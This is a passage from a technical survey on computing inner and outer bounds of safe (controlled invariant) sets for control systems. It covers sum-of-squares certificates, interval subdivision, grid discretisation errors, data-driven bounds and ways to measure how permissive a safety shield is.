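| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 |
| 0.397 | 0.63 | 0.63 | \|x\| ≤ 0.63 |
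| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | \|x\| ≤ 0.25 |

The closed-loop outer bound can also reduce the loss from a low degree. States that stay in X forever never leave this bound, so the designer can replace X with it in the inner program without changing the set being approximated. In example C, replacing X with the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 makes the degree-2 polynomial v = x² − ¼ a valid certificate, which gives every state with |x| < 0.5.

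The outer program can also yield a controller. Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013), in *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems*, study the region of attraction, the states that a controller can steer to a given target set without breaking a constraint. They compute an outer bound, extract a polynomial controller from the program's solution, and then compute an inner bound for the closed loop. All three steps are convex. To avoid multiplying the controller by the occupation measure in the first step, they treat the product as a new measure, which records how much input the controller uses in each region. In the second step, they look for a polynomial controller that reproduces the moments of this measure as closely as possible within the input limits.

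The inner bound is invariant if, for example, the target set is invariant. The last step uses one fixed controller, which may account for part of the gap between the two bounds.

### Exit times and finite-time guarantees

The inner program also has a version in terms of measures, which follows the trajectories that leave X until they reach its boundary. Without discounting, the total mass of the occupation measure is the total time these trajectories spend in X. Oustry and colleagues keep this mass finite by assuming that the average exit time is finite. They define this average as the integral of the exit time over all states that eventually leave, divided by the volume of X.

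In example C with u = −x/4, a state at a small distance d beyond 0.5 takes roughly 2 ln(1/d) time units to leave X, and the average exit time is finite. For the system x′ = x² on the same interval, a state at distance d above zero takes about 1/d time units to leave, and the average exit time is infinite.

They then limit the average exit time to a chosen value T, which adds a scalar variable u ≥ 0 (not the control input) to the program for v and w. The first condition becomes grad v · f ≤ u, and the objective gains a penalty of uT times the volume of X. If u is positive, v can rise at a rate of up to u, so a state with v = −0.1 is guaranteed to stay in X only for a time of 0.1/u, and the guarantee lasts forever only if u is zero.

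Oustry and colleagues prove that if T exceeds the true average exit time, u tends to zero as the degree grows, and the optimal value converges to the volume of the states that can't stay in X. The proof also assumes that the velocity points strictly into X wherever the invariant set touches the boundary of X, so a trajectory that grazes the boundary, moving parallel to it, violates the assumption. If either assumption fails, the inner bounds may not converge to the true set, but any solution with u = 0 still gives a valid inner bound.

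An earlier method uses a finite time horizon. Korda, Henrion and Jones (2012), in *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems*, look for states from which a system without inputs stays in X until a fixed time and is then in a target set. They compute an outer bound on the complement, the states from which the system hits the boundary of X or misses the target. The rest of X is an inner bound. If the target is a known invariant set, every state in the inner bound is safe forever, because the system reaches the target and stays there.

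One of the two test systems is the closed loop of example C, with a time limit of 10 and the target |x| < 0.3. The other is a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state test system, which must reach a disc of radius 0.5 after 1 time unit. The table gives the share of the true region's volume that the inner bound missed.

| Test system | Degree | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop of example C | 16 | 11.4% |
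| Closed loop of example C | 28 | 4.54% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 9 | 18.3% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 18 | 3.1% |

Lowering only the degree of w, as in the outer program, gave much tighter bounds of low degree. Shrinking X helped as well.

### Both bounds on one plot

Oustry and colleagues tested their program on a Van der Pol oscillator in the unit disc:

x₁′ = −2x₂, x₂′ = 0.8x₁ + 10(1.02²x₁² − 0.2)x₂.

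Trajectories that start inside a certain closed curve spiral in towards the origin, and the others eventually leave the disc. The invariant set touches the unit circle, apparently at points where the trajectory only grazes it, so the convergence theorem probably doesn't cover this test.

They computed inner bounds at degrees 12 and 14 and plotted them with outer bounds from Korda and colleagues' method. The inner bounds touched the unit circle, as the true set does. The outer bounds were the same at both degrees and extended beyond the disc, which is harmless because the designer can discard everything outside X. They did not report the area between the bounds.

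The variable u was about 10⁻⁷ at degree 12 and 10⁻⁶ at degree 14. With u at 10⁻⁷, a state with v = −0.1 is certain to stay in the disc for a million time units, if the solver's other errors are negligible. Solving the program with u fixed at zero gave the same inner bounds.

The method failed at lower and higher degrees. At low degrees, the solver found only polynomials with coefficients around 10⁻⁵, which violated several constraints, including the requirement that v be nonnegative on the boundary. Example C suggests an explanation. Its program had no useful solution below degree 8, but v = 0 was always available. When v is nearly zero, small solver errors can change its sign, making the set {v < 0} meaningless.

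At high degrees, the coefficients reached 10⁵ or more, and the plots again made little sense. Oustry and colleagues blame the monomial basis, as Korda and colleagues did for the Julia sets. With coefficients of 10⁵, a relative error of 10⁻⁸ becomes an absolute error of 0.001. A higher degree therefore may not give a better inner bound in practice.

### Alternating between set and controller

A designer without a good controller can alternate between improving the set and improving the controller. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) alternate between two convex searches. The first finds a new h with the controller and multipliers fixed, and the second finds a new controller and multipliers with h fixed. They also require h_new − σh_old ≥ 0, where σ is a sum of squares, so the new set contains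 the old one.

This condition does not force the set to grow, since h_new = h_old satisfies it. Ebrahimi Toulkani and Ghabcheloo also require h_new ≥ γ on the edge of the old set, for some γ > 0. If the solver finds a solution, the new set is strictly larger.

Even so, the result depends on the starting point and on the choices made along the way. In example C, suppose the search starts with a gain of 0.25 and the interval |x| ≤ 0.5. Any gain from 0.25 to 0.5 keeps this interval invariant, so the controller search may return any of them. If it returns 0.4, the next interval is |x| ≤ 0.625, which is nearly the whole MCI set, but if it returns 0.5, the interval can't grow.

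Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, start from a small set already known to be safe. They use an alternating procedure to find a larger set from which a controller can reach the small one within a fixed time. The method needs a valid starting set, and they note that it generally finds only a local optimum.

Chaubey and colleagues tested their method on a five-state vehicle and a six-state multirotor that had to avoid a round obstacle. When h had degree 4, the certified sets contained about 56 per cent of 10,000 random states for each machine. The computation took 5.9 minutes for the vehicle and 114 minutes for the multirotor.

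Another experiment in the same paper suggests that most of the remaining states could also be kept safe. It combined several certificates, each with a fixed constant input, and together they covered over 99 per cent of test states for both machines. The two experiments may not have used the same range of states, but relying on a single degree-4 polynomial was probably a large part of the reason for the earlier experiment's lower coverage.

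### Checking the certificate

An error in an outer bound may lead the designer to misjudge how much a better shield could permit, but an error in an inner bound can make the shield unsafe. Suppose that in example C, a faulty certificate implies that u = −x/4 keeps every state with |x| ≤ 0.6 safe. The shield then lets the agent reach x = 0.55 and switches to this controller, and the state leaves X about 2.9 time units later. Full input would have kept the state in X, but the shield relied on the faulty certificate and applied u = −x/4 instead.

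Adding a constant to v, which repairs outer bounds, fixes only some of the errors in inner bounds. If v falls to −θ on the boundary of X, the designer can use the smaller set {v < −θ}. But if grad v · f is slightly positive somewhere, v may keep increasing, and adding a constant can't prevent that.

Requiring a margin everywhere doesn't work either, because f, and therefore grad v · f, is zero at any state where the closed loop is at rest. But invariance needs the condition only at the edge of the inner set. In the degree-8 certificate for example C, the edge is at |x| = 0.221. There grad v · f is −0.67, compared with zero at the origin, so a small error at the edge does no harm. The designer can also add a margin to the constraints, as Chaubey and colleagues do by requiring h to be at most −ε on the unsafe side of each constraint, for some ε > 0.

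After the solver stops, the designer can check the result by holding h and the controller fixed and solving again for the multipliers alone, which is a convex problem. Chaubey and colleagues checked their certificates this way, raising the degree of the multipliers until the proof succeeded at degree 12. The check still uses a numerical solver, so rounding errors remain.

The designer has to check the sum-of-squares proof itself to rule those out. The proof consists of writing a polynomial as mᵀQm, where m is a list of monomials and Q is a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) factors such matrices in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. If all the diagonal entries of one factor are certainly positive, so are the eigenvalues of Q. *Nonlinear Craig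 Interpolant Generation* (2019) uses an ordinary floating-point factorisation and allows for its largest possible rounding error. Both tests can confirm the original matrix only if its eigenvalues are safely above zero.

That is a problem whenever the polynomial is zero at some point, because Q then has a zero eigenvalue. The expression for −grad v · f in example C has several zeros, including one at the origin. *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (2009) warns that more precision often doesn't help in such cases. The designer can sometimes factor out the known zeros, or prove the condition only near the edge of the set.

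An exact check avoids rounding error. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) describes how to turn the solver's decimals into simple fractions, such as 0.41667 into 5/12, then verify the result with computer algebra. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that the identity for example C is exact in this sense. Solving the whole program exactly is also possible, but *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes that this works only for small problems.

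These checks are still needed even when the solver has a correctness proof. For *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming*, Hart (2026) wrote a solver in Rust and directed Claude, an AI model, to produce a machine-checked proof that the solver is correct. The proof treats floating-point operations as exact and guarantees only that the solution approximately satisfies the constraints.

The outer bound provides one more test of the inner certificate, and it takes almost no extra work. If any state lies in the inner bound but outside a validated outer bound for the same problem, the inner certificate is wrong. In example C, the closed-loop outer bound |x| ≤ 0.5 shows that the claim about 0.6 is false.

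## Other nonlinear systems: subdividing or sampling the state space

Sum-of-squares programs require polynomials, but many machines have dynamics with sines, switches or lookup tables. For these systems, an engineer can run the same backward iteration as in the linear case, using boxes instead of polytopes. This only requires a way to bound where the system can go from a whole box of states.

### Sorting boxes

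Interval arithmetic provides such a bound by replacing each number in a formula with a range. For x − x² with x between 0 and 1, both terms have the range [0, 1], so subtracting them gives [−1, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.25]. The computed range is wider because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both contain the same x. It never misses a possible value, and the excess shrinks as the boxes get smaller.

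Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, use this to approximate pre(S) ∩ S for discrete-time systems with finitely many inputs. Their algorithm takes a box of states in S, bounds the next states under each input, and sorts the box:

- If some input sends the whole box into S, the box is surely able to return.
- If every input sends the whole box outside S, the box is surely unable to return.
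- Otherwise the box is undecided. The algorithm halves it along its longest side and sorts both halves, unless the box is already narrower than a chosen precision ε.

If example A allows only the inputs −1, 0 and 1, its MCI set is still [−1, 1], because u = −1 keeps every state from 0 to 1 in that interval, and u = 1 does the same for the negative states. Suppose the algorithm starts from X and stops splitting at width 0.25. The table shows the positive half, where u = −1 is the strongest correction.

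| Box | Next states with u = −1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | able |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 2 | able |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 2 to 2.5 | undecided |
| 1.75 to 2 | 2.5 to 3 | unable |

Keeping the undecided box gives [−1.75, 1.75], and dropping it gives [−1.5, 1.5], the exact answer for this step. One pass therefore gives both an outer and an inner bound, but the next pass can start from only one of them. Li and Liu therefore run the iteration twice, keeping the undecided boxes in the outer run and dropping them in the inner run. In this example, the outer run stops at [−1.5, 1.5] and the inner run at [−1, 1], the exact MCI set. With boxes half as wide, the outer run stops at [−1.25, 1.25].

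The inner run stops only when a pass removes nothing. Every remaining box has an input that sends all of its states back into the set, so the set is controlled invariant. The algorithm also records these inputs, so a shield can look them up. Li and Liu call the resulting controller for one of their examples least restrictive, but if an input is safe in only part of a box, the controller can still block it throughout the box. Shields computed on grids do the same.

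### Precision and margins

Both runs always finish because there are only finitely many boxes of the smallest size. Li and Liu prove that the outer sets shrink towards the MCI set as ε goes to zero, and that a smaller ε never gives a larger outer set. The sets from occupation measures do not have this second property.

The inner run's guarantee requires a safety margin. A set is r-robustly controlled invariant if every state in it has an input that leads to a point inside the set and at least r from its boundary. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If Lε ≤ r, the inner bound contains every r-robustly controlled invariant set in X, so an empty inner bound proves that X contains no such set.

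In example A with three inputs, L is 2 and the set [−0.75, 0.75] has a margin of 0.25, so the inner bound is guaranteed to contain this set when ε = 0.125. The coarser boxes in the table have no such guarantee, but they still gave the whole MCI set, partly because box edges happened to fall at −1 and 1.

Without a margin, the inner run can find nothing even when an invariant set exists. If each step rotates the state around the origin, every disc centred there is invariant, but no state moves further inside its disc. Li and Liu's inner algorithm then returns the empty set at any precision. An empty inner bound with a non-empty outer bound therefore does not show whether a shield exists. The margin is usually unknown for nonlinear systems, so Li and Liu suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it until the inner run returns a non-empty set.

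For a nonlinear system with two states and no input, they plotted both bounds. The outer bound used a precision of ε = 0.004. An inner bound with the same precision covered 97.9 per cent of the outer bound's area, so at most 2.1 per cent was undecided. With ε = 0.03, the inner bound still covered 94.9 per cent.

They also compared their inner algorithm with a shield computed on a uniform grid. The system was an inverted pendulum on a cart, approximated in discrete time with steps of 0.01 seconds. One task was to keep the pendulum within 0.05 radians of upright, and the other was to keep it leaning by 0.10 to 0.17 radians. Its angular speed could not exceed 0.01 radians per second.

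| Task | Method | Finest width | Cells | Share of region found safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Uniform grid | 0.001 | 1,881 | 2.8% | 41.1 s |
| Upright | Subdivision | 0.001 | 156 | 99.2% | 1.9 s |
| Leaning | Uniform grid | 0.0005 | 5,421 | 0% | not given |
| Leaning | Subdivision | 0.001 | 187 | 99.1% | 2.3 s |

The uniform grid did badly on the leaning pendulum because it used a crude bound on how far nearby trajectories spread apart. Nearly all the states it rejected could be kept safe. In a third test, on a voltage converter with two switching modes, subdivision took 43.9 seconds, and only one of three grid-based tools was faster.

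### Inputs from a continuous range

Most motors accept any input in a range. An engineer can still use Li and Liu's algorithm by trying a finite sample of inputs. The inner bound stays valid because every sampled input is admissible, but the outer bound may become invalid. In example A with only the inputs −0.5 and 0.5, the MCI set is [−0.5, 0.5], so an outer bound for this restricted system could exclude states such as 0.8, which the full range of inputs can keep safe.

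*Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* avoids sampling for systems whose inputs enter linearly, x⁺ = f₀(x) + g(x)u. For a small box of states, changing u mostly shifts the set of next states without changing its shape. The method encloses the next states in a polytope, adds a margin for the variation of g within the box, and computes every shift that puts the polytope inside the current set. That set is a union of boxes and may have holes, so the method first finds the shifts that put the polytope inside the set's convex hull, then removes those that make it overlap a hole.

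In example A, the box from 0.5 to 0.75 leads to states from 1 to 1.5 before the input is added. To land all of these in [−1, 1], the input must shift them by between −2 and −0.5, and the motor can supply the part of that range from −1 to −0.5. So the calculation gives a range of permitted inputs for the box as well as a verdict.

The result is an inner bound with the same kind of guarantee as Li and Liu's. The paper compares the two methods on an upright pendulum with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 and a precision of 0.001. An accelerated version updates the current set after each discarded box instead of at the end of a pass.

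| Method | Inputs tried | Time | Share of region found safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | 10 | 0.12 s | 59.8% |
| Li and Liu | 1,000 | 0.59 s | 97.9% |
| Control-affine | whole range | 0.54 s | 97.9% |
| Control-affine, accelerated | whole range | 0.63 s | 97.9% |

With one input, sampling 1,000 values works as well as using the whole range and takes about as long. With two inputs, the same spacing would require a million combinations, so the control-affine method should have a larger advantage, but the paper does not test this. The method's most computationally demanding step is subtracting the holes, and the best algorithms for that take exponential time in the worst case.

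Both methods work in discrete time. *Bracketing largest invariant sets of dynamical systems* (Le Mézo, 2019) also subdivides the state space to compute inner and outer bounds, but for paths in continuous time. The thesis introduces "mazes", a way to represent sets of paths on a computer, and extends them to systems with inputs. The motivation was to find safe routes for underwater robots that drift with ocean currents.

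### Errors on a plain grid

Many programs for computing safe sets pick one point per cell, compute the next state from that point, and round it to the nearest grid point or interpolate between neighbours, rather than bounding where the whole cell can go. Viability algorithms do this to find the MCI set directly. Hamilton–Jacobi methods solve a differential equation on the grid to give each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin that would ever occur under the best controller. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, warn that at finite resolution the result of either kind of method may be neither an inner nor an outer bound. The result becomes exact only in the limit of an ever finer grid.

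The system x⁺ = 3x + u with |x| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 1 shows both errors. Its MCI set is [−0.5, 0.5]. On a grid with points 0.6 apart, the strongest correction, u = −1, takes 0.6 to 0.8, which the program rounds back to 0.6. The program therefore keeps the whole cell around 0.6, which extends to 0.9, although every state above 0.5 eventually violates |x| ≤ 2 whatever the inputs. With points 0.3 apart, it rounds 0.8 up to 0.9 and rejects the cell from 0.45 to 0.75, including the safe states from 0.45 to 0.5.

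For a valid bound, the engineer must account for rounding. A state can be up to half a grid spacing from its grid point, and one step can triple that distance. As with modelling error, the engineer assumes this error hurts the controller when computing an inner bound and helps it when computing an outer bound. The outer bound also allows the controller another half spacing for the final rounding. The table gives the half-width of the resulting sets, counting whole cells.

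| Grid spacing | Inner bound | Plain grid | Outer bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

As the grid gets finer, the plain result goes from too large to too small and back to too large. An engineer who didn't already know the correct answer could not tell whether a given result was too large or too small.

### Discretisation error as an opponent

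*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) computes an inner bound of this kind for miniature race cars. It adds a disturbance as large as the possible discretisation error and treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the disturbance. The controller may react to that choice because the disturbance represents the car's position within its cell, which cameras above the track can measure. If a grid point remains in the computed set, every state in its cell has an input that leads to another cell whose grid point also remains.

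A computer also has to reduce the disturbances to a finite list, which would weaken the opponent and could leave unsafe points in the computed safe set. Liniger and Lygeros correct for this by working out, for each disturbance on the list, which of the disturbances in between lead to the same grid point. Their corrected algorithm gives a guaranteed inner bound for the model, provided the list of inputs is finite.

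The model had four state variables: two for the car's position, one for its direction, and one for which of 129 combinations of speed and turning it was using. The track was 37 cm wide. The researchers compared the plain viability algorithm with the robust one on two grids.

| Distance between points | Grid points | Plain algorithm | Robust algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 65.5 million | 5 hours | 44 hours |
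| 3 cm | 157 million | 12 hours | 110 hours |

The plain algorithm kept about 35 per cent of the points on every grid tested. The robust algorithm kept fewer on coarse grids but approached that share as the grid became finer. This suggests that the remaining difference is mostly discretisation error. However, the plain result is not a proved outer bound, so the comparison doesn't establish how many more states could be kept safe.

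The allowance for error can also remove the whole set. With obstacles in difficult places on the track, the robust set was empty on the coarse grid, even though a controller using the plain set drove around them. The cars in this model cannot stop, so there was no trivial safe state.

The guarantee covers only the simplified model that plans the route. In a simulation with more realistic tyres, the car was outside the track limits for 1 of 10,000 time steps with the coarse robust set and for 6 with the fine one.

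### Two values for each cell

Tabbara and colleagues compute bounds on the Hamilton–Jacobi value itself. Let l(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is positive exactly when x is acceptable. The value V(x) is the smallest margin along the trajectory from x under the best possible control. If V(x) is 0.2, the system can stay at least 0.2 from every obstacle forever.

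For each cell, the method bounds l from both sides and lists every cell that the next state could fall in. It then repeats two updates until nothing changes:

- new lower value = the smaller of the lowest margin in the cell and the best lower value that an input can guarantee, taking the worst possible next cell;
- new upper value = the smaller of the highest margin in the cell and the best upper value that an input could achieve, taking the best possible next cell.

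A cell is certainly safe if its final lower value is positive, and certainly doomed if its upper value is zero or negative. This holds at any grid size, but a coarse grid may leave many cells undecided. The method splits those cells and starts again.

The upper value is valid even if the engineer stops the updates early. If it is zero or negative after k updates, every trajectory from the cell fails within k steps. The lower value starts too high and falls, so it is valid only after the updates converge.

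The upper value must also account for every admissible input. When inputs are continuous, Tabbara and colleagues widen each predicted set of next states by the most that the next state could change between a sampled input and any other input near it. In example A with the samples −0.5 and 0.5, this adds 0.5 on each side, which restores the full range from −1 to 1. The lower value doesn't need this widening.

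One test of the method used a car that moves at constant speed in a square, around a circular obstacle, and can turn left, turn right or go straight. On a grid of 120 cells per axis, or 1.73 million cells, the method found 56 per cent of the cells surely safe and 27 per cent surely doomed. The undecided 17 per cent make up nearly a quarter of the outer bound. The bound assumes only three steering inputs, so a car that can steer more finely might be safe in some of the cells counted as doomed. The guarantee covers only the moments when the program checks the car, every 0.3 seconds, and does not include errors from numerically integrating the equations of motion.

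### The cost of more dimensions

In the worst case, Li and Liu's algorithm ends up with as many boxes as a uniform grid has cells, which is 10¹² for six state variables at 100 cells per axis.

Subdivision usually does better because it can keep large boxes in the interior and refine only near the edge of the set. But the edge has only one dimension fewer than the space, so covering it at the same resolution takes on the order of 100 boxes in two dimensions and 10¹⁰ in six.

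Tabbara and colleagues encountered this limit in tests on a related problem, in which a system must reach a target without entering a forbidden region. For systems with two to four state variables, their method classified between 88 and 98 per cent of the state space in about 5 to 32 minutes. For a bicycle model with five state variables, it had classified only 11.5 per cent when it ran out of memory on a computer with 18 GB.

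### Bounds from observed transitions

The method in *Computing controlled invariant sets from data using convex optimization* (Korda, 2020) works when there is no model of the machine, only a record of its behavior. It requires only pairs of a state and the next state, not the inputs that caused the transitions.

The method modifies the system so that it never leaves X. Whenever the original system's next state would be outside X, the modified system moves to the nearest point of X and incurs a penalty equal to the distance, up to a maximum of 1. Let v*(x) be the smallest total discounted penalty that a controller can achieve from x, with discount factor α. States in the MCI set have v* = 0, and all others have v* > 0.

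Now take any function v that satisfies

v(x) ≤ penalty + αv(next state of the modified system)

for every possible transition. Applying this repeatedly along a trajectory shows that v can't exceed v*, so v is at most zero on the MCI set. The states with v ≤ 0 are therefore an outer bound. To make it tight, the program looks for the v with the largest average. Both the condition and the average are linear in v, so this is a linear program.

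In example A with α = ½, the function v = 2(|x| − 1) meets the condition and gives the exact MCI set. From x = 2, the strongest correction leads to 3. The modified system then incurs a penalty of 1 and returns to 2, and this repeats at every later step. The total penalty is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, which equals v(2).

To solve the program with data, Korda writes v as a combination of chosen functions and imposes the condition only at the observed transitions. This gives an ordinary linear program, which Korda tested on systems with up to ten state variables. But imposing fewer conditions allows v to be larger, so the set where v ≤ 0 may exclude some safe states. The full program is certain to give an outer bound, while the sampled version guarantees only that the error in volume is small with high probability, and the number of samples this requires depends on quantities that are hard to estimate.

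The range of inputs in the data matters too. If the record for example A contains only inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, it looks like the record of a machine with a weaker motor, whose MCI set is [−0.5, 0.5]. More data from the same input range will not recover the safe states between 0.5 and 1.

### Certain bounds for a black box

An engineer who knows a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics can use data to compute guaranteed inner and outer bounds on the largest safe set. If an input takes an observed state xᵢ to xᵢ⁺, the same input takes any state within distance d of xᵢ to within Ld of xᵢ⁺. Each observed transition therefore bounds the next states of a box around xᵢ, as interval arithmetic would, and the engineer can sort the boxes in the same way.

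An inner bound needs much less data than an outer bound. In example A with boxes of width 0.25, X contains 16 boxes. One transition from the centre of each box is enough to prove that [−1, 1] is controlled invariant, if the input is −1 on the positive side and 1 on the negative side. To show that a box is doomed, the engineer must rule out every input. If each observed input stands for a range of width 0.25, this takes eight transitions per box, up to 128 in all, and gives an outer bound of [−1.5, 1.5].

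Measurement errors of known size only widen the predicted ranges. Estimating a Lipschitz constant from the same data is a bigger problem, because the steepest change in a finite set of exact measurements can't exceed the true constant and is usually smaller. An inner or outer bound based on the estimate may therefore be wrong.

The number of transitions required grows with dimension, as the number of grid cells does. Korda's program can avoid this growth by using relatively few functions to represent v, but its result is not guaranteed with certainty.

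### Enlarging a shield as data arrive

A shield can start with a small inner bound and use new transitions to enlarge it while the machine is running. The agent must not try inputs that could make a failure unavoidable, so the data have to come from states and inputs already known to be safe.

Suppose the only information available in example A is that u = −2x keeps the state in [−0.5, 0.5] and that the Lipschitz constant is 2. At x = 0.5, the shield applies u = −1, and the next state is 0. From 0.5 + d, the same input must lead to a state within 2d of 0, which is in the known safe set if d is at most 0.25. The shield can therefore add the states up to 0.75 to that set. A transition from −0.5 likewise lets it add the states down to −0.75.

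From 0.75, the input −1 leads to 0.5, which lets the shield extend the set to 0.875. The next extension reaches 0.9375. The growing iteration produced the same half-widths with a known model. The machine never has to enter a state that the shield has not yet proved safe.

Each of these extensions is guaranteed to be safe as long as the Lipschitz constant is valid and the machine does not change. If the designer uses a statistical model of the dynamics instead, each extension is safe only with some probability, and the risks can add up. If each extension has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 100 is wrong could be as high as 10 per cent.

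## Reading the gap as lost permissiveness

When both bounds describe the same problem, the gap between them is at most how much more freedom a better shield could give the agent. An engineer deciding whether to keep working on a shield needs to put a number on that gap, but the usual ways of calculating it can make the same gap look small or large.

### Measuring sets of states

The most common measure is the volume ratio, the volume of the inner bound divided by that of the outer bound. After four steps of each iteration in example A, the inner bound is [−0.9375, 0.9375] and the outer bound is [−1.0625, 1.0625], so the ratio is 0.882. The MCI set is no larger than the outer bound, so the inner bound must cover at least 88.2 per cent of the MCI set. The true figure is 93.75 per cent. For complicated shapes, the engineer can estimate the ratio by drawing random states from the outer bound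 and finding the fraction that lie in the inner bound. The ratio doesn't show whether the missing states are in a place the machine never visits or in one it has to pass through.

The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two sets are. When one lies inside the other, it is the greatest distance from any point of the larger set to the nearest point of the smaller one. For these two intervals, it is 0.125. It doesn't measure how many states are missing, because a thin spike on the outer bound can make the distance large while adding almost no volume.

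The scaling factor is the largest s for which the inner bound contains the set being compared with it, scaled towards the origin by s. If the inner bound contains s times the outer bound, it also contains s times the MCI set, so the engineer can guarantee this without knowing the MCI set. In example A, s is again 0.882. With more state variables, s reflects only the worst direction, and it depends on which point the sets shrink towards.

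*Computation of the Largest Constraint Admissible Set for Linear Continuous-Time Systems* (Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann, 2014) lets the designer choose the scaling factor in advance. The method applies to a linear system with a fixed, stabilising controller and seeks the states from which this controller never breaks a limit. It computes the set for a sampled version of the system, then shrinks it by a factor of 1 − ε. The sampling interval must be short enough that the state can't cross the resulting margin between samples. The shrunken set is then safe at all times and contains 1 − ε times the largest set for that controller.

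A factor close to 1 here is weak evidence of closeness to the MCI set, because a different controller might keep many more states safe. The largest set for a fixed controller is a fair benchmark only for other certificates of the same closed loop. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves that, for a system with a fixed rule of motion, a filter built on that set never intervenes in a state that a correct certificate would accept.

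### The effect of dimension

Scaling a set by a factor s in n dimensions multiplies its volume by sⁿ. In six dimensions, an inner bound that contains a 0.95-scaled copy of the MCI set may therefore cover as little as 73.5 per cent of the MCI set's volume, even though it reaches at least 95 per cent of the way to the edge in every direction.

| State variables | Volume left after scaling by 0.95 | Scaling that leaves half the volume |
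|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 0.71 |
| 6 | 73.5% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 0.93 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 0.97 |

To compare systems of different sizes, the engineer can take the n-th root of the volume ratio, where n is the number of states, to get the average shrinkage per dimension. For the trucks with trailers, the ellipsoids covered 4.6 per cent of the MCI volume with three states and 0.3 per cent with five. The roots are 0.36 and 0.31, so most of that fifteenfold drop comes from the two extra dimensions. Because the root is only an average, it can hide cases where a set keeps its full width in four directions and loses nearly all of it in the fifth.

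### Counting actions as well as states

None of these measures includes the actions. To include them, the engineer can compute the volume of all permitted state–action pairs (x, u), with x in S and u in C_S(x). In example A with the exact MCI set, a state x between 0 and 1 permits inputs from −1 to 1 − 2x, a range of width 2 − 2x. Integrating this width from 0 to 1 gives 1, and the negative states add another 1, so the total area is 2. The table compares this area with the two bounds after four iterations.

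| | Inner bound | MCI set | Outer bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width | 0.9375 | 1 | 1.0625 |
| Permitted inputs at x = 0.4 | −1 to 0.1375 | −1 to 0.2 | −1 to 0.2625 |
| State–action area | 1.873 | 2 | 2.125 |

The two bounds alone imply that a better shield would add at most 0.252 to the area, or 13.5 per cent of what the present shield permits. The best possible shield would in fact add 6.8 per cent.

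Here the share of permitted pairs, 93.7 per cent, is almost the same as the share of states. The two shares can differ widely when a shield permits fewer actions than its safe set would allow. The grid shield with cells of width 0.2 covers almost the whole MCI set, but its permitted pairs cover an area of only 1.6, a fifth less than the maximum.

Some designers restrict actions on purpose. *Set-Based Control Barrier Functions and Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) turns a convex controlled invariant set of a linear system into a barrier function h(x) = 1 − γ(x). Here γ(x) is the smallest factor by which the set can be scaled and still contain x, so h is 1 at the origin and 0 at the edge. The shield lets h fall by at most a fraction s of its current value per step. With s = 1, it permits every input that keeps the next state in the set. A smaller s lowers the speed at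 which the machine can approach the edge.

In example A with the exact MCI set, h is 1 − |x|. Setting s = 0.2 shrinks the permitted inputs at x = 0.4 from [−1, 0.2] to [−1, −0.28]. The total area of permitted state–action pairs falls from 2 to 0.97, so the shield forbids about half of the harmless pairs even though its safe set is exact. Wabersich and colleagues tested values of s from 0.2 to 1 on a two-state electric motor whose maximal set they could compute. Smaller values led to earlier interventions and stronger damping near the edge. A designer may well accept the lost permissiveness to avoid abrupt overrides, but a better safe set would not recover it.

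High dimension affects this measure even more. For a linear system without disturbances, with convex limits around the origin, a scaling factor of s guarantees a share of sⁿ⁺ᵐ of the permitted pairs, where m is the number of inputs. With six states, two inputs and s = 0.95, that is 66 per cent. In continuous time, a shield that overrides only at the edge permits every input in the interior, so the state–action volume is the volume of the safe set times the volume of U. The measure gives every action the same weight, including actions the agent would never propose.

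### Both bounds for the trolley

Example B, the trolley between two walls, shows how much of a gap a better shield could close. Its MCI set has area 11/3 (about 3.667) and requires x₁ ≤ 1 − x₂²/2 when the trolley moves right.

Suppose a cautious designer assumes that the brakes have only half their real strength. The stopping distance from speed x₂ is then x₂² instead of x₂²/2, so the shield requires x₁ ≤ 1 − x₂², with the mirror condition for leftward motion. Braking at half strength keeps the trolley in this set, so the set is a valid inner bound. The two excluded corners each have area 1/3, which leaves an area of 10/3, or about 3.333.

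The outer bound is the set of states from which the trolley can stay in X for 0.5 time units. If its speed is at most 0.5, it can stop within that time, so the exact condition applies. If it is faster, it still moves x₂/2 − 1/8 to the right during 0.5 time units of full braking, so it must start with x₁ ≤ 9/8 − x₂/2. Each excluded corner now has area 7/48, and the outer bound has area 3.708.

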